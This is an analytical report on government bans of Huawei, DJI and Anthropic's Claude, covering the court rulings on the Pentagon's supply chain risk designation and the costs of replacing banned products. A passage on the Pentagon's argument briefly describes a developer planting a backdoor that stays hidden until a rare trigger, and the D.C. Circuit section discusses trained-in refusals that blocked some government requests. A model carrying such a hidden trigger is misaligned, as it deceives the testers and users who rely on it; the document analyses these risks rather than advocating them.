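The best public technical evidence on Huawei points to bad engineering. British inspectors reported in 2019 that the company's code had serious flaws, which Britain's cyber security agency did not attribute to Chinese state interference. Such flaws are dangerous because hackers from any country can exploit them, and Chinese intelligence could do so without Huawei's help. They also make a deliberate backdoor harder to recognise, since a planted weakness may look just like a programmer's mistake. Finding a weakness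 therefore proves very little about whether it was deliberate.

A government that banned Huawei for bad engineering would have to compare its code with that of its European rivals, Ericsson and Nokia, and lift the ban once Huawei had fixed its products. The fear that the Chinese government could compel Huawei to act on its behalf would justify a ban even if the code were flawless. Governments that use both arguments should say which of them Huawei could address.

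The Texas court that rejected Huawei's bill-of-attainder claim had no more need to test the evidence of espionage than Tatel did.

### DJI

Public suspicion of DJI has mostly concerned data. A drone records where it flies and captures footage that may show a power station or a crime scene. In August 2017, an intelligence office of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement in Los Angeles judged with "moderate confidence" that the company was passing data on American infrastructure and policing to the Chinese government. The office relied on an unnamed source, and DJI denied the claim.

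Outside tests have been somewhat more reassuring. In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton examined three DJI models for an American drone company and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI or to China. A few weeks later the French security firm Synacktiv reported that one of DJI's Android apps could update itself without going through Google's app store. Both findings can be true, because DJI could have used such an update to change what its app did after the drones were tested. DJI also offers a "local data mode" that stops its flight apps from exchanging data with its servers, and the drones can fly without an internet connection. These options let a careful user remove much of the capability that the security argument depends on.

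DJI's lawsuit challenged the company's place on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The case did not depend on where DJI's data go, because that is not a criterion under the law behind that list.

In September 2025, Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the Pentagon's listing of DJI but rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons for it (*SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2025). The Pentagon had called DJI state-owned because a state investment company had bought shares in it, but could not say how many. It had inferred an affiliation with China's industry ministry from one employee's past research project and from DJI's help in drafting a safety standard for civilian drones. It had also claimed that DJI's headquarters was in a zone in Xi'an that combined military and civilian industry, although the headquarters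 is in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away.

McNabb (2025) reported in *DJI Responds to U.S. Court Ruling, Reaffirms No Military Ties* that DJI presented the ruling as confirmation that it had no military ties. Friedman had found only that the Pentagon lacked evidence for these claims of military ties, not that the claims were false. DJI had said in its own complaint that it rented an office in a zone in Xi'an that Friedman accepted was a military-civil one. He could not count this because the Pentagon had overlooked it when making its decision.

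Two grounds were left: state support and the military uses of DJI's drones. China's economic planning agency, which has a role in preparing the country for war, had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", one of 1,636, and a Chinese article described the subsidies and tax breaks that came with this status. DJI objected that makers of dishwashers and sausages had received the same recognition. Friedman replied that such companies would not be listed on that basis alone, because the law also required a finding that the company contributed to China's defence industry. He found that DJI did, because its drones had substantial military uses. Russian and Ukrainian forces had fitted them with small explosives. In his view, DJI's policy against combat use made no difference, because the technology was useful to armies whatever the company wanted.

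The D.C. Circuit reversed the finding about the defence industry on 14 August 2026. Judge Garcia (2026), in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, pointed out that the Pentagon had blacked out every word of its explanation except the heading. A court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave, but Friedman had not looked at the secret reasons and had supplied his own from the government's briefs and other parts of its report.

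The court upheld the finding about state support under a standard that requires little evidence from the government. "Substantial evidence" means only what a reasonable person might accept as adequate, and Garcia noted that this threshold is "not high". The article described the support that recognised companies generally receive but did not show that DJI had received any of it. The court allowed the Pentagon to infer that it had, partly because DJI had taken many other subsidies. The court gave no weight to DJI's denial, which came from the company's lawyers.

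DJI also complained that the Pentagon had listed it without warning. Garcia held that DJI had no constitutional right to a warning because it had not shown that the listing broadly shut it out of its trade. DJI had lost some customers but still dominated the world market, and a company with a smaller share of that market might have had a better claim.

The ruling did not take DJI off the list (McNabb, 2026, *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation*). The case went back to the district court, which may now read the classified explanation and decide whether DJI or its lawyers can see any of it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had relisted the company in June 2026 for a longer set of reasons, including an alleged affiliation with the People's Armed Police. Garcia said it was unclear whether the facts supported the new reasons. If the Pentagon proves them, it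 will show that DJI is close to the Chinese state, which bears on whether the state could compel it to act. That would not show whether the drones send anything to China, which the law does not require the Pentagon to establish.

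## Whether a company's own contract terms can make it a security risk

The cases against Kaspersky, Huawei and DJI all depend on the possibility that a foreign state might give the company orders. Anthropic has no such state behind it. The Pentagon argued instead that the company's own wishes made its product dangerous, and it inferred those wishes mainly from two restrictions that Anthropic refused to drop from a contract. Two federal courts have reached different conclusions about that argument.

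### From a contract term to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and until early 2026 the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Military customers already had looser terms than commercial ones. They could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but never for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Lethal autonomous warfare here means the model picks a target and launches a strike by itself.

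In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause for the military and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He made the engineering argument that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The surveillance argument is partly a complaint that the law is out of date, and the Pentagon could fairly reply that updating it is Congress's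 job. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Both sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave The New York Times an interview. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

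Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later found these threats inconsistent, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. They are not quite contradictory, because a government can need a tool and distrust its maker, but a government that feared sabotage by a company would have little reason to force that company to keep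 supplying it.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to the demand. Trump posted his order at 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, and Hegseth's post followed.

Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on Monday 2 March, one business day after the posts. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal determination, relying on both section 3252 and FASCSA, and Anthropic received notice of it on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in its brief that the FASCSA determination did not reach the company until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

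The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems within 180 days and to add the prohibition to contractors' contracts. Lin dated the order to 5 March, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion, gives 6 March.

### The Pentagon's argument

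Michael's memorandum contained the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation. Its reasoning comes down to this:

- An AI model is a "black box" that may contain hidden biases or backdoors.
- Its supplier could disable it or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation.
- Anthropic had shown that it wanted to limit what the military did, and it had become hostile.
- The military cannot depend in wartime on a supplier with both the means and a motive to interfere.
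- So Anthropic's products posed an unacceptable risk.

The first step is true, but it applies to every developer, since all their models are opaque in this way. The government conceded in court that Anthropic's models were no riskier than the rest.

The claim about interference during an operation was wrong, because Anthropic has no access to a model once it runs on Pentagon systems. Michael had also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic fed it new data, but a deployed model does not change. In a court declaration on 17 March, he still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from updates. By the summer, the government had told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that real-time access was not its "true concern".

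The government's remaining concern, that Anthropic might poison a future version before delivering it, is more plausible. A developer could train a model to behave normally except when given a rare cue, and testers who never tried that cue would notice nothing. But each new Claude model must pass tests that use prompts imitating real tasks, and the government offered no evidence that these tests would miss a planted flaw. It also did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found anything wrong. And because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, it could have kept the one it had tested, though it would have fallen behind as newer models came out.

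The best evidence that Anthropic had a motive for sabotage was its two restrictions, since a company with strong convictions about a use has some reason to prevent it. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to leave, whereas a saboteur would be more likely to sign the clause without objecting.

Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later explained that he was referring to a 4 December meeting where Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operations. The Pentagon had good reason to refuse such a term, since an officer under attack should not have to call a software company for permission. But the demand is poor evidence that Anthropic would tamper with its product.

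His other example was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to a company that supplied software for it. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Finally, Michael complained that Anthropic had been "engaging in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". This was the point least related to the security of military computers, and it hurt the government more than any other in Lin's court.

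Even a sound argument for distrusting Anthropic would not have shown that the Pentagon needed a special power, because it was always free to stop buying Claude. The government's best answer was that ending its own purchases would not keep Claude out of products its contractors supplied. But Michael had not given that reason in March, and Lin thought the ordinary rules on excluded subcontractors could probably deal with the problem.

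### The California ruling

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without commenting publicly. It also argued that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without being punished, and that Michael would not have kept negotiating if the company's public statements had been the problem.

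Lin was not persuaded. The restrictions had been in place for two years, and nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about Anthropic in that time. Hegseth first threatened a designation after the dispute became public, and his post attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". She inferred from the continuing negotiations that officials were ready to make a quiet deal once they had punished the company publicly. Her inference is open to doubt, because the government may instead have been using the designation as leverage to get its clause. But that would not help the Pentagon much either, since section 3252 is not a bargaining tool.

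The government has more freedom to react to the speech of its contractors than to that of other citizens, because courts consider its interests as a customer. Lin held that this leniency did not apply, since the measures went far beyond the government's own contracts, and that the government would have lost even if it had applied. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

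She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by damaging its reputation and taking away its right to compete for federal work without first telling it why. She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, another company on its list of Chinese military companies, a chance to respond before listing it. (DJI had just lost with a different version of this claim.) A warning would also have helped the Pentagon, because Anthropic could have sent a letter correcting the Pentagon's mistake about access to deployed models.

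The designation also violated section 3252 itself. In Lin's reading, the statute targets covert acts and hacks, and a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on a contract term. Hegseth also skipped the law's safeguards. He declared that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. The Pentagon's regulations still required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, although Congress had dropped that requirement from the statute. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment instead, and explained that a 2025 reorganisation had given his office the task.

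The government barely defended Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute allowed such an order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. She refused. Hegseth had never withdrawn the order, and the Pentagon could enforce it without an announcement by denying new contracts to firms that ignored it. Several law firms had already warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

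Anthropic lost one claim because Lin held that it had not shown that the president lacked authority to tell every agency to stop using its products. Her ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could issue a similar order for better reasons and after a fair procedure.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered Anthropic's case. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and were unwilling to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable"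 and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

Katsas and Rao formed the majority that upheld the exclusion on 25 September. Anthropic had argued that Congress wrote FASCSA to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so a supply chain risk must involve ill intent. The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of the statute's words. As CCIA recounts, it took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the majority considered "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

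According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, such as a refusal to help make biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a "constitution" whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. Such restrictions had already blocked some government users' requests, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract terms ruled out using Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority concluded that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work as needed.

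This argument is better than Michael's because it depends on neither a secret plot nor a remote off switch. If a model has learned to refuse something, it will refuse on a classified server too. The weak point is the connection with the two contract terms, which Anthropic could not enforce on a model it had delivered. One of the refusals the government relied on, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, came from the commercial version of Claude. The majority's concern makes most sense as a fear about later versions, which Anthropic could train to refuse whatever its contract forbade. Every other developer that trains its models to refuse some requests could do the same, including those that accepted the Pentagon's clause.

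The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond, and that the Pentagon had acted because of the refused contract term, not because of the company's support for regulating AI.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, argued that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they cannot remove Amodei. This is a strong argument for insisting on the clause, but a weaker one for treating a supplier that rejects it as a security risk, since the Pentagon could buy from someone else.

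In California, the government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was its real concern, Anthropic could not have resolved it by accepting the clause, and Lin took the argument as conceding this. The argument also fits poorly with the D.C. Circuit's finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing the clause.

Judge Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. Using the same rules of interpretation along with the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. She also pointed out that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable would at once be a definite manipulator rather than merely a risk.

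The statute's wording allows both readings. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words indicate which threats the law was meant to address. Henderson's reading seems better, mainly because the majority's reading covers so much ordinary business.

### A map that must not be used for targeting

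Suppose a company sells the Pentagon digital maps under a licence that forbids using them to choose targets. The company has no foreign ties, and it pointed out the restriction before the sale. On the majority's reading, whether the company is a supply chain risk depends largely on how its software works.

If the maps are stored on the Pentagon's own computers and the company cannot access them, an officer who breaks the licence sees the same map as everyone else. The company has denied a use in the majority's sense by declining to allow it, but it does not control anything. It can complain of a breach of contract, but it is probably not a supply chain risk because it cannot manipulate the product.

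If a company builds its software to block attempts to send coordinates to a weapon, it is a supply chain risk on the majority's reading, because it designed its product to withhold a function. Its reasons and its honesty about the feature make no difference. Henderson would disagree, since the company has deceived nobody.

The hardest case is a map with no such block, made by a company that sends monthly updates and could add one. FASCSA covers the *risk* of someone manipulating a product, so the company need not have done anything yet. An official would look for signs of what it might do, the most obvious being the licence. Anthropic's situation is close to this, although the Pentagon tests every new Claude model before installing it. A contract term can therefore become evidence of a security risk whenever the seller has the technical means to act on it, as most sellers of online software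 do.

The same logic applies to a program that stops working when the customer has not paid, or that limits how many people can use it at once. A defence secretary is unlikely to exclude a supplier over that, but the definition alone would not prevent it. Suppliers have to rely on the law's other conditions, that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The mapping company could argue that the Pentagon should just buy different maps. Anthropic was in much the same position because it had offered to help the Pentagon switch, but the exclusion still stood. If judges defer to the Pentagon on necessity, these conditions give suppliers little protection.

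Requiring bad motive also has a drawback. If a targeting system fails in battle because a distant subcontractor's component refuses a request, the soldiers are in the same danger whether or not the licence mentioned the restriction. The Pentagon needs a way to keep such components out, but it could require in its contracts that no component restrict lawful military use, much as Hegseth's January instruction did for AI services. This rule would treat all suppliers alike, and a company that could not meet it would lose the sale without being labelled a threat to the country.

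### What each ruling left in force

Both rulings can stand because they deal with different orders. Lin could not rule on the FASCSA exclusion, which only the D.C. Circuit can review. The D.C. Circuit was not hearing an appeal from her decision, because appeals from California go to the Ninth Circuit. The government had challenged Lin's March preliminary order there, but both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

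| Measure | What it forbade | After 27 August | After 25 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Use of Anthropic's products by any federal agency | Blocked | Blocked |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Blocked | Blocked |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's products in contracts for national security systems | Set aside | Set aside |
| FASCSA exclusion | Claude in the Pentagon's information systems, whether the department or a contractor puts it there | In force | In force |

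The September ruling changed little in practice because the exclusion had been in force all along. MeriTalk reported in April that the exclusion stopped contractors from using Anthropic's models on defence contracts. A civilian agency can still buy Claude, and an aircraft maker can use it to design airliners, though Lin's ruling does not require anyone to do so.

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. Hegseth made both findings on the same day, and according to Bot Mutiny, the reasons the D.C. Circuit reviewed also came largely from a memorandum by an under secretary. Lin concluded that Hegseth wanted to punish a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that he was responding to a refused contract term. Lin had more evidence of punishment because the case before her included the two posts and the wider bans they announced. Still, the courts gave conflicting accounts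 of his motive for a single decision, and neither has the authority to correct the other.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. The company warned that American firms risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands, as reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

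Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The former officials' support shows that not everyone who has run such agencies shares Hegseth's view of what the military needs, but it is not evidence of what Congress meant by "manipulate".

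On 20 November, with the petition still undecided, Morse predicted that the court would grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Granting the petition would normally vacate the September judgment but would not by itself lift the exclusion, so Claude would stay out of the Pentagon's systems while the full court heard the case.

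## What it costs to replace a banned product

The Pentagon has to work without Claude while the D.C. Circuit considers whether to rehear Anthropic's case. The cost of replacing a banned product consists of the price of substitutes, the labour of switching, and the work left undone in the meantime. The labour includes finding every copy of the old product, testing its replacement and retraining staff. Official estimates often leave out the undone work because, unlike the other two parts, it produces no invoices.

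If a phase-out period lets users keep the old product until a new one works, they lose little work, but the danger that justified the ban continues in the meantime. Requiring them to stop at once ends the danger sooner but may also halt their work.

### Huawei equipment in the United States

Many small American phone companies, mostly rural, bought Huawei and ZTE equipment because it was cheap. The FCC now pays them to remove, destroy and replace it through its "rip and replace" programme. Congress provided $1.9 billion for this in December 2020. Carriers asked for about $5.6 billion and the FCC approved $4.98 billion, which left the programme $3.08 billion short, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

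At first the FCC could offer small carriers only about 40 percent of their approved costs. A carrier can't replace two-fifths of its network and leave the rest indefinitely, and carriers repeatedly told the FCC that the shortfall was delaying their work. In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion, and most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish.

Most carriers missed the deadline. The FCC reported that by December 2025 carriers had certified the work as complete for only 13 of 126 applications. Six months later the number had risen to 53, and most of the remaining carriers had received extensions. At that pace, the last will finish around May 2027, more than seven years after the programme became law. It may take longer, because the deadline probably caused a rush and the remaining sites are likely to be the difficult ones.

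About 35 percent of the carriers that sent the FCC progress updates in spring 2026 had trouble getting new equipment, up from 17 percent in the previous report. Worker shortages and bad weather each affected 15 percent, and some carriers were waiting for permits to work on federal land. Carriers stop sending updates once they finish, so slower carriers make up more of the sample each time, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that conditions got worse.

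The FCC's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per application. Dividing the full $4.98 billion by 126 gives $39.5 million. This is an upper limit, because some of the money went to Level 3, a larger company outside that group. By 29 May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, or about $11.8 million per application. The final average should fall between the two figures, as the unfinished carriers still have bills to send. (A carrier can file more than one application, so the cost per carrier is higher.)

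These sums overstate the cost of the ban itself, because the carriers are getting new equipment in place of old, some of which they would have had to replace within a few years anyway.

Equipment and labour account for nearly all of the measured cost, though the FCC's report to Congress doesn't give separate figures for them. Customers mostly kept their phone service because carriers left the Huawei equipment running until they could replace it. The main unfinished task was removing the equipment, so a risk that Congress had judged unacceptable remained.

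The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026 from a spectrum auction that drew $3.572 billion in winning bids, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction* (2026). The public still bore the cost, because the Treasury normally keeps the proceeds of such auctions.

### Huawei equipment in Britain

Britain left its phone companies to pay for the removal. When the government announced the 2027 deadline in July 2020, Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that its restrictions on Huawei would cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years in total.

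The delay looked like the larger cost. In 2019 the consultancy Assembly estimated, for the industry group Mobile UK, that a delay of 18 to 24 months would cost the British economy between £4.5 billion and £6.8 billion. Phone companies had an interest in a high number, but even half the lower figure would have exceeded Dowden's estimate of the direct cost.

The long phase-out period made the work much easier. Just before the announcement, BT, which owns Britain's largest mobile network, said that removing Huawei in three years would cause outages and that it would ideally like seven. BT got more than seven years, and then said it could meet the new deadline within the £500 million it had already set aside for an earlier, milder set of limits. An operator with that much time can replace many masts during ordinary upgrades, without sending a crew to each one twice.

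In October 2022 the British government gave operators until the end of 2023, eleven months longer than planned, to remove Huawei equipment from the core of their networks, which handles calls and data from all the masts. BT missed the extended deadline for some of its older 2G and 3G services.

The forecast delay to 5G is harder to confirm. In April 2023 the government said that most of the population could already get a 5G signal, a target it had meant to reach by 2027. There may still have been a delay, since the target was modest and nobody knows how quickly the networks would have grown with Huawei's equipment. The final cost may never be known either, because much of it is mixed in with the operators' normal spending.

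### DJI drones

Removing a banned drone takes almost no labour, since its owner can stop flying it. The cost depends on the work the drone no longer does and on the price and quality of its replacement.

The US Interior Department, which manages about a fifth of the country's land, grounded its fleet of more than 800 drones in October 2019 because they came from China or contained Chinese parts. It made an exception for emergencies such as wildfires, but this helped less with fire prevention. To prevent wildfires, crews deliberately burn dry undergrowth before it can feed one, and some drones can start these controlled burns by dropping small incendiary balls. Without drones, the department has to send a helicopter or people on foot, which is more dangerous.

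In 2020 the Financial Times reported on an internal memo in which the department's aviation office expected to complete only 28 percent of the controlled burns it could have done with its full drone fleet. This forecast came from officials who wanted their drones back, and the pandemic also disrupted fieldwork that year. Still, it suggests that a ban can do harm that does not appear in any equipment budget, such as damage from a fire that spreads through a forest crews had meant to burn.

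According to another internal memo, reported in early 2021, the government-approved substitutes cost eight to fourteen times as much as the drones the department had bought earlier, and would meet only about a fifth of its needs. American manufacturers have had several years to improve, so these figures are a poor guide to today's market.

In April 2023, a similar ban in Florida required police and fire services to stop using drones from any maker not on a state list, which excluded DJI. An Orlando police officer told state senators that the department had experienced five failures in eighteen months with approved drones and none in five years with DJI's. This is one department's experience, and drones can fail for many reasons, but others also complained that the approved models were less capable and more expensive.

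The state set aside $25 million for replacements, while the grounded drones were worth $200 million by one widely repeated estimate. Even if that estimate was much too high, many departments had to find money elsewhere or fly fewer drones. A small fire service that had three drones and can afford to replace only one may still reach every emergency, but sometimes later.

The FCC's December 2025 listing of foreign-made drones imposes costs more gradually, because owners have to buy a replacement only when a drone breaks or wears out. There seem to be no official figures yet on how the listing has affected prices in 2026.

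### Claude in the civilian agencies

Most civilian agencies switched Claude off within days, and some within hours. Evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that the Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order, a Friday. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, a platform that agencies share. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks.

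Agencies could drop Claude quickly because many civil servants used it as a chatbot or writing aid and could switch to another. But some agencies acted before they knew what depended on it. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and told staff the next working day to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI.

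Judge Lin's preliminary order of 26 March blocked the government-wide ban after less than four weeks. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the hours lost. The loss was probably small for most office work but could have been larger for the paused nuclear projects.

### Claude in the Pentagon

Replacing Claude was much harder for the Pentagon. Until shortly before the ban, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*). OpenAI's new contract covered classified work, but the Pentagon still had to install and test OpenAI's models.

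Claude's most sensitive use was in Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir that analyses classified data and helps choose and rank targets. Capital Brief, citing The Washington Post, reported that Claude was part of Maven during the American campaign in Iran. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

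The military kept using Claude in a war for weeks after calling it an unacceptable risk. This may well have been sensible, but it implies that officials thought losing the tool immediately would be worse than keeping it for a while.

Maven also shows that removal can involve more than changing the model. According to press reports repeated by Parameter, Palantir had built parts of the system with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and would have to rebuild some of it. By 10 September, Emil Michael had told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). If Stanley's estimate was right, the change probably took about three months once it began.

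The rest took longer, and the deadline moved twice. The six months in Hegseth's post would have ended on 27 August. The chief information officer's March memo allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A second memo on 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved it to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Lin had issued her preliminary order a week earlier, which may explain the change.

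Paperwork took up much of the time. The Air Force did not issue its own instruction, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory asked contractors in a letter to report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and to remove the products by 1 September. Some contractors had earlier notice, but a firm that first learned of the deadline from that letter had less than eight weeks to meet it.

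Even the report could be difficult to write, because software companies build on one another's products and a contractor may not know that a program it licenses sends requests to Claude. Trade associations told Lin that their members would have to re-engineer what they sold to the government to keep their Pentagon contracts. These firms do much of the work of removing Claude, and the Pentagon's accounts include the cost of that work only if the firms can pass it on in their prices.

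Contractors also had a reason to go slowly, since a court might overturn the ban and a firm that had already removed Claude would have paid for nothing. Fine Day Radio, retelling press reports from March, described officials and contractors weighing whether to switch quickly or unwind their use in an easily reversible way. One agency's chief information officer planned to wait for a settlement. Some staff were using Claude to build new workflows while they still had it, which would have made removal more expensive.

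On 10 September, eight days after the deadline set in March, Michael said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. In August he had said that more than 90 percent of Anthropic's software was already gone from the department's systems, according to Harici's *Pentagon to fully purge Anthropic AI from systems by end of September*. The last tenth may have been slow, or the two figures may have measured different things. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic, and there seems to be no public count of systems to check his figures against. There also seems to be no official figure for what the removal cost.

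### What replaced Claude

The main replacements were OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Both joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster" than either. He had an interest in praising the replacements, and the comparison may also have been unfair to Claude, since the Pentagon had little reason to install Anthropic's newer models while it was removing the old ones.

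Michael made a better argument when he said that, whatever one thought of Anthropic, the Pentagon was wrong to rely on a single model when the best one can change every month. In remarks reported by MeriTalk, he said the department had invited four leading developers to supply models. The ban removed one of them, but if the department would have bought and tested several models anyway, only part of the cost of replacing Claude is due to the ban.

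Evidence of lost work is thinner. Parameter reported that some staff went back to Excel for queries that Claude used to handle, and that programmers resented losing Claude Code. In September one official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could produce the same amount of work as four hours on government systems. The ban doesn't explain most of that difference. The official complained that GenAI.mil had no API, could not run agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) and did not work inside an email inbox. Putting Claude on the same platform would not have fixed any of those problems.

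On this evidence, the labour of removing the banned product was probably the largest part of the Pentagon's replacement cost. The department could easily afford the available substitutes, and the phase-out period let the most important work continue.

### Swapping a model and swapping a radio mast

An AI model is easier to replace than a radio mast in several ways. The work requires no climbing or permits, and snow doesn't delay it. Rival models accept requests in ordinary English, so a prompt written for Claude will usually get a usable answer from ChatGPT. One data centre can serve thousands of users, whereas a phone company has to visit each of its masts. The Pentagon also already has procedures for switching models, because it does so at every upgrade.

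A banned model is hard to replace because of what people have built around it. A prompt that reliably produces a correct database query from one model may produce a subtly wrong one from another. Engineers usually find out quickly when a radio fails, but a worse answer from a model can look as convincing as a good one. An organisation that uses agents to sort thousands of documents therefore has to retest them with the new model, including on unusual cases that may come up only once a month. In a system that helps choose targets, this testing matters far more than the price of the software.

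Models are also harder to find than telecom equipment. A carrier knows where its masts are, but a contractor may have to ask its software suppliers which models they use, and those suppliers may have to ask their own. A supplier can then change the model behind its product without any visible sign.

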